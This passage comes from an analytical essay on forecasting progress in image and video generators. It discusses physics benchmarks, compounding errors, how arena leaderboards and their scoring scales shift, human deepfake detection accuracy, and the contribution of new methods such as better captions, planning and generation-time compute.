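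Another experiment tested which features a model preserves when it is shown a combination absent from its training data. A model trained on red balls and blue squares was given the opening frames of a video showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the blue ball turned into a blue square or the red square into a red ball. Across tests with other pairs of features, the models consistently preserved colour most, then size, then speed, then shape.

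The training loss may explain that order. Changing a ball's colour alters every pixel of the ball, whereas turning it into a square alters only the corners. The team tested this with rings, because turning a ring into a ball fills in the hole and so changes many more pixels. Colour no longer always took priority over shape, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

### How a small average error hides a wrong outcome

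The loss averages the error over the whole picture, but the detail that matters may occupy very little of it. Suppose a frame has 1,000 patches with equal errors, and five of them show whether a ball went through a gap. If a new model cuts the error by 2% on the other 995 patches and doubles it on those five, the average error still falls by about 1.5%. Kang and colleagues saw real cases of this kind, in which a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel and the model produced plausible clips of the ball doing the wrong thing.

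The same problem affects similarity scores for commercial models. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) gave eight video models the first frame of simulated scenes with falling, rolling and colliding objects, then compared the generated videos with the simulations. Models with higher SSIM, a measure of image similarity, tended to have larger errors in the objects' paths, with a correlation of 0.89. Wan 2.2 had the highest SSIM (0.925), while Seedance 2.0 Fast had the lowest (0.722) but the most accurate paths. Eight models are a small sample, but the same pattern held in most individual clips. Further training on 5,000 simulated clips reduced Wan 2.2's path error by about 20% but hardly changed its SSIM.

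Errors also compound over a sequence. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets nine in a row right is p⁹.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Chance that all nine are right (p⁹) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 98% | 83% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.8% | 98% |

Raising p from 80% to 90% triples the chance of a perfect sequence. To produce a perfect sequence 98% of the time, a model can get only about one step in 450 wrong. The same arithmetic produced the sudden jump in the earlier example of ten-digit answers from language models.

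Accuracy on the cube falls more steeply in the later turns than this formula predicts. After training on 5 million clips, the 1-billion-parameter model got 71% of all still frames right but only 10% of the ninth still frames. If it had been equally likely to go wrong at every turn and had never recovered from a mistake, 10% at the ninth turn would imply an average of about 34%. The real average is about twice that, so the mistakes must be concentrated in the later turns, when more of the colours depend on moves the camera did not show.

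Guo and colleagues measured how much of this comes from earlier mistakes by giving the model the true video up to the start of each turn. Accuracy on the ninth frame rose from 10% to 45%, so accumulated errors are a large part of the problem, though the model still failed more than half the time. The validation loss does not measure accumulated errors, because the researchers compute it with the true earlier frames as input.

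Errors also compound in scenes where nothing is hidden. In Jain and Wu's tests, every model made its largest path errors in free fall, the scene in which a single object drops. A small error near the start of a fall shifts every later position, whereas errors in a collision are confined to a shorter event.

### Do models trained on web video escape the problem?

One objection to Kang and colleagues is that their models saw only a narrow range of simulated scenes, while commercial models train on enormous collections of real footage. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) argues that commercial models learn physical principles implicitly from this footage. Its example is Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with believable gravity and deformation.

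Some of Kang and colleagues' own results support the reply. When they removed a block of speeds from the middle of the collision data, with training examples still surrounding the gap, the errors inside the gap stayed small. A large enough video collection could surround most of the scenes people ask for, so the model would rarely need to extrapolate.

They also took Stable Video Diffusion, a model pretrained on internet video, and trained it further on the constant-speed scene. Its error was 0.05 inside the training range and 0.91 outside, both higher than for a model trained from scratch. I don't think this settles much, because the model is old and 300,000 steps on one very plain scene may have overwritten some of what it had learned from real video.

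A 2026 survey, *World Models*, concludes that current models capture regularities associated with physical behaviour, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws. That may be enough for ordinary footage, but tests that measure the physics directly show where it is not.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 40 tasks with measurable answers. In free fall, for instance, distance should grow with the square of the time. Physics makes up 85% of the score and visual consistency the other 15%. A video that fails the consistency check gets no physics points. The table shows the two best models and Wan 2.2 on a selection of tasks.

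| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 |
| Two charged spheres repelling | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 |
| Reflection of a light beam | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.8 |
| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 |

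Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the eight models averaged only 26.6 on that task. No model scored above 26.1 on the equal-mass collision, which is close to the scene Kang and colleagues simulated. A forecaster could learn very little about any one task from an average over all 40.

The measurements seem sound in clean conditions, since simulated videos that obey physical laws scored 97.5 for physics. They are less certain on generated video, where the automatic scores agreed with a human rater's ordering of two videos 52% of the time, compared with 57% agreement between human raters. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little.

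Other tests find a similar gap between showing the right objects and getting the physics right. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which scores videos using questions about them, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. The physics scores are less reliable, because Gao and colleagues report that even GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 88.4% of those about objects.

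In *PhysVid* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan showed no gain in physical common sense over the 1.3-billion-parameter version. On a test called VideoPhy, the larger version matched prompts better (0.52 against 0.46), but both scored 0.24 for physical common sense. On a second test, the larger version was slightly worse at physics (0.59 against 0.61). PhysVid itself, a 1.7-billion-parameter model designed with physics in mind, beat both on physics, scoring 0.32 on VideoPhy and 0.64 on the second test. Two sizes of one model are weak evidence about scaling in general.

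Scores for physics are nevertheless rising. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments. A score of 100 would mean that a video matches the recording as well as a second take of the same experiment does. In June 2026, the six models tested scored between about 25 and 35. By mid-September, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported a score of 45.5 for the model it introduced, the highest of 17 models. The two sets of models differ, so the increase is only a rough measure of three months' progress.

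Sora 2's score, by contrast, fell. With the benchmark's original prompts, Rädsch and colleagues measured 40.6 in October 2025, shortly after the model's release, 16.0 that December and 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the drop is many times larger than the variation between repeated runs in April. Rewriting the prompts to follow OpenAI's advice raised the April score to 26.5, partly by stopping unwanted camera movement.

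## Can people's preferences be forecast?

Forecasters can predict the direction of people's preferences but not much more. Voters comparing image generators from different years usually prefer the newer ones, but the yearly margin has varied widely. The same two models can also be far apart on one leaderboard and tied on another.

### From votes to a score

Two organisations run the best-known leaderboards for generated media: Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Both ask people to choose between two outputs made from the same prompt, without telling them which model made which. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then finds the scores that best explain all the votes.

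If one model scores d points more than another, its expected share of the votes between them is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For the 242-point lead that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had when it entered Arena, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Divide the lead by 400: 242/400 = 0.605.
2. Raise 10 to minus that power: 10^(−0.605) = 0.248.
3. Divide 1 by 1.248 to get 0.80, or 80% of the votes.

For a 24-point lead, the second step gives 0.871 and the result is 53%, which is hard to distinguish from a tie without thousands of votes.

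The formula also predicts contests that nobody has held. A model that beats a second one two to one is 120 points ahead of it. If the second beats a third three to one, it is 191 points ahead of that. The first should then lead the third by 311 points and beat it six to one. Real preferences don't have to be this consistent. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, describes a test by the image company Everypixel in which 13 production professionals compared generated images with each other and with photographs. GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage when judges compared the two directly. (With so few judges, chance could also explain the mismatch.)

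Only the differences between scores matter, so their overall level is set by convention. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets that level by fixing the score of one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000.

### The April 2026 jump

On 16 December 2025, OpenAI's best model scored 1,264 and Google's scored 1,235 on LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). By February the gap was 11 points, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces Arena's rankings. On 21 April, Arena (2026) announced that GPT-Image-2 had entered at 1,512, and called the model's 242-point lead over Google's Nano Banana 2 the largest Arena had seen. The same day, Arena announced smaller leads for the model in image editing, of 125 points for edits to a single image and 90 for edits that combine several.

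GPT-Image-2's score fell 131 points, from 1,512 in April to about 1,381 in August. The August figure is calculated from Arena's *See the full Image Edit leaderboard*, which reports that Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 entered on 10 August at 1,336, 45 points behind GPT-Image-2. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 5 May Arena updated GPT-Image-2's score to reflect "Arena's full user base", which suggests that the April votes came from a narrower group. The changelog doesn't explain the rest of the fall.

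Later gains at the top were smaller. OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 in September. Its better version, Sunburst, leads Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1,195 points, 24 ahead of GPT Image 2. On 29 November, it also led Arena's art category with 1,422 points, 47 ahead of GPT Image 2. The newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst was second with 1,418. A 4-point difference means little, but it does show that a newer version does not necessarily score higher. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) presents that release mainly as faster and more precise at editing.

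| Comparison | Leaderboard | Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best over Google's best | Arena, December 2025 | 29 | 54% |
| GPT Image 1.5 over Gemini 3 Pro Image | Arena, February 2026 | 11 | 52% |
| GPT-Image-2 over Nano Banana 2 | Arena, April 2026 | 242 | 80% |
| GPT-Image-2 over MAI-Image-2.6 | Arena, August 2026 | 45 | 56% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst over GPT-Image-2 | Arena, art only, November 2026 | 47 | 57% |
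| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst over GPT Image 2 | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | 24 | 53% |

Competitors improved faster than the leader over the summer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5, enough to win 61% of votes between the two. In the last week of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the overall image ranking in 11th place with 1,296 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That score would have placed second in April, although scores from different months are only roughly comparable.

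### Why GPT Image 2 lost 168 points

The clearest example of that problem is on Artificial Analysis, where GPT Image 2 scored 1,339 around June 2026 and 1,171 by September. The table shows the five highest-rated models from June, all of which also have a September score.

| Model | About June | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1,339 | 1,171 | −168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,265 | 1,105 | −160 |
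| Nano Banana 2 | 1,255 | 1,124 | −131 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1,265 | 1,020 | −245 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | 1,230 | 993 | −237 |

All five fell by at least 131 points, so most of GPT Image 2's drop looks like a change of scale. Its lead over GPT Image 1.5 hardly changed, from 74 points to 66. The June scores came from public votes on Artificial Analysis's website. The September scores come from evaluators the company screens in advance and include only votes on a new set of prompts.

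HiDream's model went from level with GPT Image 1.5 to 85 points behind it, so its expected share of votes against that model fell from 50% to 38%. A change of scale alone would not have done this, because it would have lowered every model's score by the same amount. The new evaluators see short hints about what each prompt is testing and must spend a minimum time on each image before voting, so they may notice mistakes that casual voters miss. The prompts also changed, and it's unclear from these scores whether the new evaluators or the new prompts mattered more.

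The size of OpenAI's April lead also depends on who votes. Arena's users gave GPT-Image-2 a lead of 242 points over Nano Banana 2. On Artificial Analysis the lead was 84 points in June and 47 in September, which correspond to 62% and 57% of the votes. The set-ups differ slightly, since Arena tested OpenAI's model at medium quality and Google's with web search. Still, a forecaster who treated 242 points as the size of the improvement would probably have overestimated it.

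The choice of prompts can widen or narrow the rating gap between two models even when neither the models nor the voters change. Each month Artificial Analysis retires prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. Suppose two models split the votes evenly on 80 of 100 prompts, and the better one wins 90% of the votes on the other 20. It then wins 58% of the votes overall, a lead of 56 points. If the company retires 60 of the tied prompts, the same model wins 70% of the votes and its lead grows to 147 points. Retiring prompts keeps the test useful for telling models apart, but leads can stay large while the models become equally good at ordinary requests.

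Arena has also changed its methods. In February 2026 it began filtering out vague or noisy image prompts, and in October it started counting votes from sessions in which an AI agent requests the images. In March it restricted video voting to the person who wrote the prompt. Before that, other members of its Discord community could also vote. A model's score can also change because of where the model runs. In August, Arena switched the scores of two Cosmos3 models from an outside host to NVIDIA's service. Anyone who fits a line to a year of published scores would mistake the effects of these changes for progress or decline in the models.

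### Video leaderboards disagree

On 1 December 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Arena's text-to-video ranking with 1,541 points, 27 ahead of the previous version. The first Omni Flash, which joined the ranking in June, had 1,511. This 30-point gain in about half a year is enough for the newest version to win 54% of votes against the first. The first Omni Flash was a larger step, scoring 143 points more than OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, which joined in October 2025. All these scores come from the same day's ranking, which reduces distortion from changes in the voting rules.

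Early placings can be misleading. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in early September. By 1 December, it was eighth in the text-to-video ranking. At least three of the seven models above it had joined that ranking before it did, so new competitors can't explain the whole fall if both placings refer to text-to-video.

Leaderboards can also differ on which of two models is better. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from around June, had ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 tied at 1,211. On its ranking for silent video, HappyHorse was 84 points ahead. On Arena in December, Seedance was 52 points ahead. HappyHorse's expected share of votes against Seedance is therefore 50%, 62% or 43%, depending on the leaderboard.

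A change of method also reversed the order of two versions of Lightricks' LTX-2.3 video model, a fast one and a more expensive "Pro" one. The fast version was 18 points ahead in June, but the Pro version leads by 49 points in a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Both rankings cover video with sound.

Mixing two groups of voters can create similar problems. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* combines votes from a paid panel with public votes cast before January 2026. Newer models have votes only from the panel, while older ones may have both.

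### Four years on one scale

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by using a single version of a leaderboard that includes old models. The September ranking from Artificial Analysis covers 165 image models released since 2022, all scored in the same fit. The table shows the best model released by the end of September each year, then the best released by the end of December each year. The last column, calculated from the gain, compares each model with the previous year's best.

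| Cut-off | Best model so far | Score | Gain | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 542 | – | – |
| September 2023 | DALL·E 3 | 776 | 234 | 79% |
| September 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] | 890 | 114 | 66% |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | 1,028 | 138 | 69% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 | 167 | 72% |
| December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | – | – |
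| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 326 | 87% |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 915 | 41 | 56% |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,105 | 190 | 75% |

The record supports a forecast that a better model will appear within a year, but its likely margin ranges from barely noticeable to very large. Yearly gains look fairly regular when measured each September. If the next one falls between 114 and 167 points, the best model of September 2027 will win 66% to 72% of votes against Sunburst. Gains measured each December in the same ranking are much less even, with only 41 points in 2024. The two sets of figures differ because progress comes in bursts, which the September dates happen to divide fairly evenly.

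The step to GPT Image 2 in April 2026 was the largest jump on Arena, but it was ordinary on this scale, which is based on other voters' preferences. It was 47 points, compared with 72 for the step from Seedream 4.0 to Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025.

These scores also depend on today's prompts, which ask for things like diagrams, small text and app designs. Most models from 2022 could do very little of this, so the table probably exaggerates how much pictures have improved on the requests people made then. Midjourney v6, which led Artificial Analysis' first image ranking according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, is now 115th.

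A fixed opponent would remove the uncertainty about rivals, but it soon becomes too weak to be useful. Sunburst should already win 98.6% of votes against Stable Diffusion 1.5, the lowest-ranked model on the list. A successor 140 points better would win 99.4%, so a substantial improvement would barely change the win rate.

### From loss to votes

The best evidence that training loss predicts human preference comes from comparing models within a single family. The Stable Diffusion 3 team found a strong correlation between the two when it varied model size and training length. Meta's 2024 report on its video model, Movie Gen, similarly describes later checkpoints with lower loss doing better in human comparisons.

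Neither result gives a formula for converting a change in loss into arena points. Such a formula would be of little use to outsiders trying to predict next year's leader, because the leading developers rarely publish training losses. A developer can reasonably expect a larger version of its own model to win more votes than a smaller one if the rest of the process stays the same.

### Telling generated media from real media

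Another way to measure quality is to ask people whether an image, voice or video is real. This test has a natural limit, because people who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time when half the examples are real.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, Diel and colleagues estimated people's average accuracy at detecting deepfakes at 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. The uncertainty ranges for all three included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. In 2025, Roca and colleagues at Microsoft reported somewhat higher accuracy for images. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz and were right 62% of the time, doing best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Both studies tested older generators, so they probably overestimate how well people would do against current ones. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT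 Images 2.5* system card that the model's "heightened realism" could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards, though this is the company's description and not a measured detection rate.

By 2022, people could no longer tell some kinds of generated image from real photographs. In an experiment by Nightingale and Farid that year, 315 people judged whether faces were real or generated by a GAN, and they were right 48% of the time. A test of whether people can detect such faces could have shown almost no progress since then. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Artificial Analysis scale rose by about 650 points, because voters could still see differences in composition, lettering and how well an image matched its prompt.

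The limit also makes a straight-line forecast misleading. If accuracy fell from 70% to 62% and then to 54%, the next step would be 46%, which is worse than guessing. This can happen only if generated images seem more authentic than photographs, and a trend towards indistinguishable images is no evidence that they will. It is more sensible to extrapolate only the part of the accuracy above 50%, much as one extrapolates only the reducible part of a loss.

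That part becomes harder to measure as it shrinks. Distinguishing 52% accuracy from guessing takes about 2,400 independent judgements at the usual 95% confidence level, and distinguishing 51% takes about 9,600. A small study that finds people "at chance" may have too few participants to detect their remaining skill.

### Better-liked images can make worse training data

Votes and detection tests cover only one or two images at a time. Researchers at the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision evaluated whole collections of generated images by training image classifiers on them. They asked each generator for pictures of 200 kinds of object, such as goldfish and brooms, using only the object's name as the prompt. They then trained the same type of network on each collection and tested it on real photographs. The arena scores below come from Artificial Analysis's September ranking.

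| Source of the training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 455 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 30.5% | 677 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 19.3% | 841 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | 38.9% | 759 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 888 |

Voters are expected to prefer Qwen-Image to Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 92% of the time, but a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was less than a quarter as accurate as one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's. Accuracy generally falls with newer generators, though Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is an exception. Newer generators also gave worse results in tests on finding and outlining objects.

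The likely cause is a lack of variety in the images from newer models, which tend to put a single object in the centre of the frame, against a plain or blurred background. On new images from the same generator, the classifier trained on Qwen-Image was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Qwen-Image classifier had learned its task very well, but the task was much easier than recognising real objects.

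Loss of detail in the autoencoder explains little of the decline. When the researchers passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and trained on the results, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. Prompts matter much more, since detailed captions made the newer models' images considerably more varied and realistic. Part of the problem is therefore how these models respond to very short prompts.

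Blind votes can't easily reveal this kind of sameness, because Artificial Analysis generates one image per prompt from each model and voters compare the images from two models. A generator that draws every goldfish in nearly the same attractive way can win those votes, even if a user who asks for 500 images of goldfish would immediately notice the repetition.

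## How much progress came from new methods that no curve contained?

New methods probably account for a large share of the progress, but that share can't be measured from public evidence. A scaling law describes one combination of network design, kind of training data and way of generating. Since 2023 developers have changed all three, usually several at once and without saying how much they also increased scale. The best estimates come from experiments that change one thing at a time. In one, a new caption format raised a test score by 16 points with the same images and the same amount of training.

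### Machine-written captions

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, and captions from the web are poor. Many leave out the background or the number of objects, and some are advertisements that barely mention the picture. OpenAI tackled this for DALL·E 3 in 2023. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a captioner, a language model that receives a numerical summary of an image and writes a description.
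2. Train it further on a small set of long captions that cover surroundings, colours, style and any lettering.
3. Run it over the whole training set, so that every image gets a new caption.
4. Train the image model on 95% new captions and 5% originals, which keep it used to the way people write.
5. At generation time, have GPT-4 expand the user's short prompt into a caption of the same detailed kind.

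To isolate the effect of the captions, the team trained identical diffusion models on the same images for 500,000 steps each. The models trained on machine-written captions scored slightly higher on CLIPScore when tested with the original captions, and markedly higher with detailed captions. A scaling law fitted to the model with web captions would have missed this gain, because neither size nor compute changed.

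The finished DALL·E 3 improved far more. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4 with vision judged 70.4% of DALL·E 3's images correct, compared with 49.0% of DALL·E 2's. Betker and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gain to the captions, because DALL·E 3 included many other improvements that they lacked the time and compute to test separately.

Their results for step 5 are easier to interpret, since each row below compares a model with itself.

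| Model | Correct, original prompts | Correct, prompts expanded by GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

Expanding the prompts helped DALL·E 3 about three times as much as it helped DALL·E 2, probably because DALL·E 3 was trained on long captions. So the value of a new method can depend on whether the developer has already adopted another.

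DALL·E 3 also inherited the captioner's weaknesses. The captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were, so DALL·E 3 was unreliable at following phrases like "to the left of". More compute with the same captions would probably not fix that.

### Why longer captions are not enough

In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, a ByteDance study, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer captions keep helping. They gave five open image models prose prompts of increasing length. An AI judge scored every model lower with its longest prompts than with its shortest.

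This doesn't contradict the DALL·E 3 result. OpenAI replaced sparse, often wrong captions with accurate ones, which added information, whereas ByteDance's longer captions mostly described the same facts in more words.

The researchers then tried structured prompts, which list the contents of an image in named fields: the scene, each object's attributes and position, and the relations between objects. They measured how much a caption reveals about its image in two ways. Grounded perplexity gain (GPG) uses a model that reads the caption once with the image and once without it:

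GPG = Σ [log p(word | image, earlier words) − log p(word | earlier words)]

If seeing the image raises a word's probability from 1% to 50%, that word adds about 3.9 (in natural logarithms). A word that is equally likely with or without the image adds nothing, so padding has little effect.

Effective detailness (ED) compares the attributes in the caption with a list that another model draws up from the image. It combines precision P (the share of the caption's attributes that the image supports) with recall R (the share of the image's attributes that the caption mentions):

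ED = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)

A caption with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.55, so false details lower the score more than missing ones.

The team trained the same model 15 times from the same starting point, changing only the captions. Making prose longer left the final loss essentially unchanged, whereas adding fields lowered it. Two formulas fitted all 15 runs closely:

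Loss = 0.4549 − 0.0000845·GPG

Loss = 0.4200·ED^(−0.2073)

As a check, the researchers fitted both relations to nine of the caption formats and predicted the loss for the other six, with average errors of 0.0005 for GPG and 0.0008 for ED. Predictions this accurate would let a developer rank new caption formats without training a model on each. However, the six were variations on formats already in the fit, and the team trained on each format only once.

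Neither formula can hold indefinitely. The straight line reaches a loss of zero, which is impossible, at a GPG of about 5,400. ED can't exceed 1, so the other formula gives no loss below 0.42 however good the captions become. Under that formula, developers can exhaust the gains from better captions.

Some of the fall in loss is also automatic, because a model given more information about an image can remove noise from it more easily. The generated images are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen-Image, an open image model, and the language model that writes its prompts, once with prose captions and once with structured ones, using the same images, training stages and budgets. On the stricter of two GenEval 2 scores, the prose version reached 56.2 and the structured version 72.5. Qwen-Image with its official prompt enhancer scored 52.8, so the extra training without structured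 captions added only 3.4 points.

### Image generation inside a language model

With DALL·E 3, GPT-4 wrote a caption and a separate diffusion model drew the picture, so anything the caption left out was lost. In GPT-4o, a single network handles the conversation, any uploaded pictures and the new image. It can therefore use what it has learned from text and revise its earlier images on request.

OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes training on the joint distribution of online images and text, followed by "aggressive post-training". OpenAI reports that the model can handle 10 to 20 different objects in a prompt, while other systems struggle with about five to eight. The announcement doesn't describe any test behind those figures, or state the model's size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

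Even the design is partly a guess. One sample image shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer passing its output to a diffusion stage that makes the pixels. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) describes several possible designs for that stage and labels them speculation.

The basic idea was several years old. heise online points to Google's Parti, an autoregressive image generator from 2022 that showed similar abilities at lower quality. The idea alone was clearly not enough, but OpenAI has not disclosed the scale of its model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the later improvement came from a bigger model.

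### Planning before drawing

Some image generators plan first, using a language model to work out what the picture should contain and where. OpenAI added a thinking mode that does this with GPT-Image-2 in April 2026, and the mode can also make several images from one prompt. Google had released this kind of planning five months earlier, in Nano Banana Pro. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* describes a default "Thinking" process that refines the composition before generation, and TechTalks' *Google's Nano Banana Pro might be the 'ChatGPT moment'* (2025) reports that the model makes interim "thought images".

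Neither company has shown how much planning helps. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 compares the two modes on safety but not on picture quality, and it discloses nothing about architecture, size, data or compute. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of GPT-Image-2's 242-point arena lead came from planning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, refers readers to the underlying language model's card for architecture and training data.

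The ByteDance study published measurements of something similar. Chen and colleagues kept one image model fixed and had language models of six sizes reason about each request, then turn it into a structured prompt. On GenEval++, another test of prompt-following, the score rose from 46.4% with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters to 86.8% with one of 397 billion. Reasoning helped every language model except the smallest, which often got stuck in loops.

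The image model's training loss stayed the same throughout. When a language model plans the picture, better language models can improve pictures without any progress in image models, and a scaling law for image models does not account for this improvement.

### Tuning on preferences

In preference tuning, people compare pairs of images from a trained generator, and the developer adjusts the generator to make the preferred kind more likely. Some methods train a second network to predict people's choices and use its scores as a reward, while others, such as Diffusion-DPO, learn from the pairs directly. This tuning no longer targets the denoising loss, so a scaling law for that loss does not apply to the result.

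Leading developers disclose little about post-training. OpenAI mentions "aggressive post-training" but does not describe the method. Google DeepMind lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback only among its safety measures and does not report its effect on quality. The Stable Diffusion 3 team did publish GenEval scores from before and after tuning, and the results were mixed.

Chen and colleagues tuned the language model that writes the prompts, without changing the image model. They first trained it on example prompts and reasoning, then had it write new prompts, generated images from them, and kept only the attempts that an AI judge rated highly. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, the final system's images beat the untuned version's by a net 42 points (the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost). This lead is stronger evidence about how AI judges rate the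 images than about how people would. The DPG-Bench score rose by only 1.3 points, from 89.4 to 90.7.

### Sound and video together

Meta's Movie Gen (2024) used a separate model to add sound to video. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, removes noise from the picture and soundtrack together, so each can influence the other at every step. This makes it easier to match speech to lip movements or a bang to an impact.

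A scaling law fitted to silent video cannot predict how well a model will generate sound. Adding sound can also close a gap in people's preferences between two models, as it did for HappyHorse and Seedance on Artificial Analysis.

### Compute at generation time

Developers can also use more compute on each image after training, for example by running a diffusion model for more steps. Each step takes more compute in a larger model. In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off between model size and number of steps in 12 image models with 39 million to 5 billion parameters. They measured the compute per image as the number of steps times the compute per step, counting one step of an 866-million-parameter model as 1 unit.

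With enough compute for 3 steps of the 866-million-parameter model, the 83-million-parameter model can take about 23 steps, and the 5-billion-parameter model can't finish one. The 83-million-parameter model had the best FID (lower is better) at that amount of compute. When each model took 50 steps, the larger models did better, with an FID of 20.1 for the 5-billion-parameter model and 23.8 for the 223-million-parameter model.

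The pattern held for three sampling methods. Small models also stayed competitive after distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what normally takes many. Mei and colleagues tested one older family of networks and measured quality with FID, without human ratings, so the exact crossover points may not apply to current products.

Smaller models do better when sampling compute is limited. Peebles and Xie seemed to find the opposite, but they compared networks at more than 100 steps, where further steps bring little improvement. A company that serves millions of users may face such a limit, so it may not offer the best model it can train.

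Another way to use compute is to generate several images and keep the best. If one attempt in four is good enough and the best one is always chosen, eight attempts will produce a good image 90% of the time. Many of the sample images in OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement are labeled "Best of 8" or similar, so they are better than the model's typical results.

A system can also correct its own work. In the ByteDance study, an AI judge compared each image with the request and listed the faults. The language model then edited the relevant fields of the prompt, and the image model generated the image again. The scores below are net preferences over a single attempt with the untuned prompt writer.

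| Maximum rounds | Untuned prompt writer | Tuned prompt writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 42.0 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 49.3 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 54.0 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 54.7 |

Most of the gain comes in the first few rounds, and raising the limit from four to eight adds about 1 point. The untuned prompt writer does worse with eight rounds than the tuned one does with one attempt, so compute at generation time did not replace better training here.

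### Do new methods form a trend?

Some forecasters may treat innovation as a steady process because many companies are looking for improvements and one of them usually finds something. On this view, the average pace could continue even if nobody can name the next method. A sceptic would reply that a handful of breakthroughs, chosen with hindsight, are too few to establish a pace.

The dates modestly support the steady view. Machine-written captions reached a leading image product, DALL·E 3, in September 2023. Generation inside a language model reached one 18 months later, in March 2025, and planning 8 months after that, in November 2025. If new methods arrive at random at a constant average rate, two arrivals in the 39 months since DALL·E 3 imply a 46% chance of at least one more within a year.

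That figure depends heavily on what counts as a new method. Stable Diffusion began using flow matching in 2024, joint generation of sound and video followed in 2025, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 used structured captions in 2026. Counting those three as new methods raises the estimate to 79%.

Early research gives some warning of which methods are coming, but not of when they will reach products. Parti used machine-written captions and autoregressive generation in 2022. The captions took a little over a year to reach a leading product, while autoregressive generation took almost three years. Even a developer's announcement doesn't show when a feature will be released. OpenAI introduced native image generation with GPT-4o in May 2024, but users had to wait ten months for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*.

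The size of an improvement is even harder to predict because it depends on the task. The table uses each company's own human ratings and assumes the usual Elo scale.

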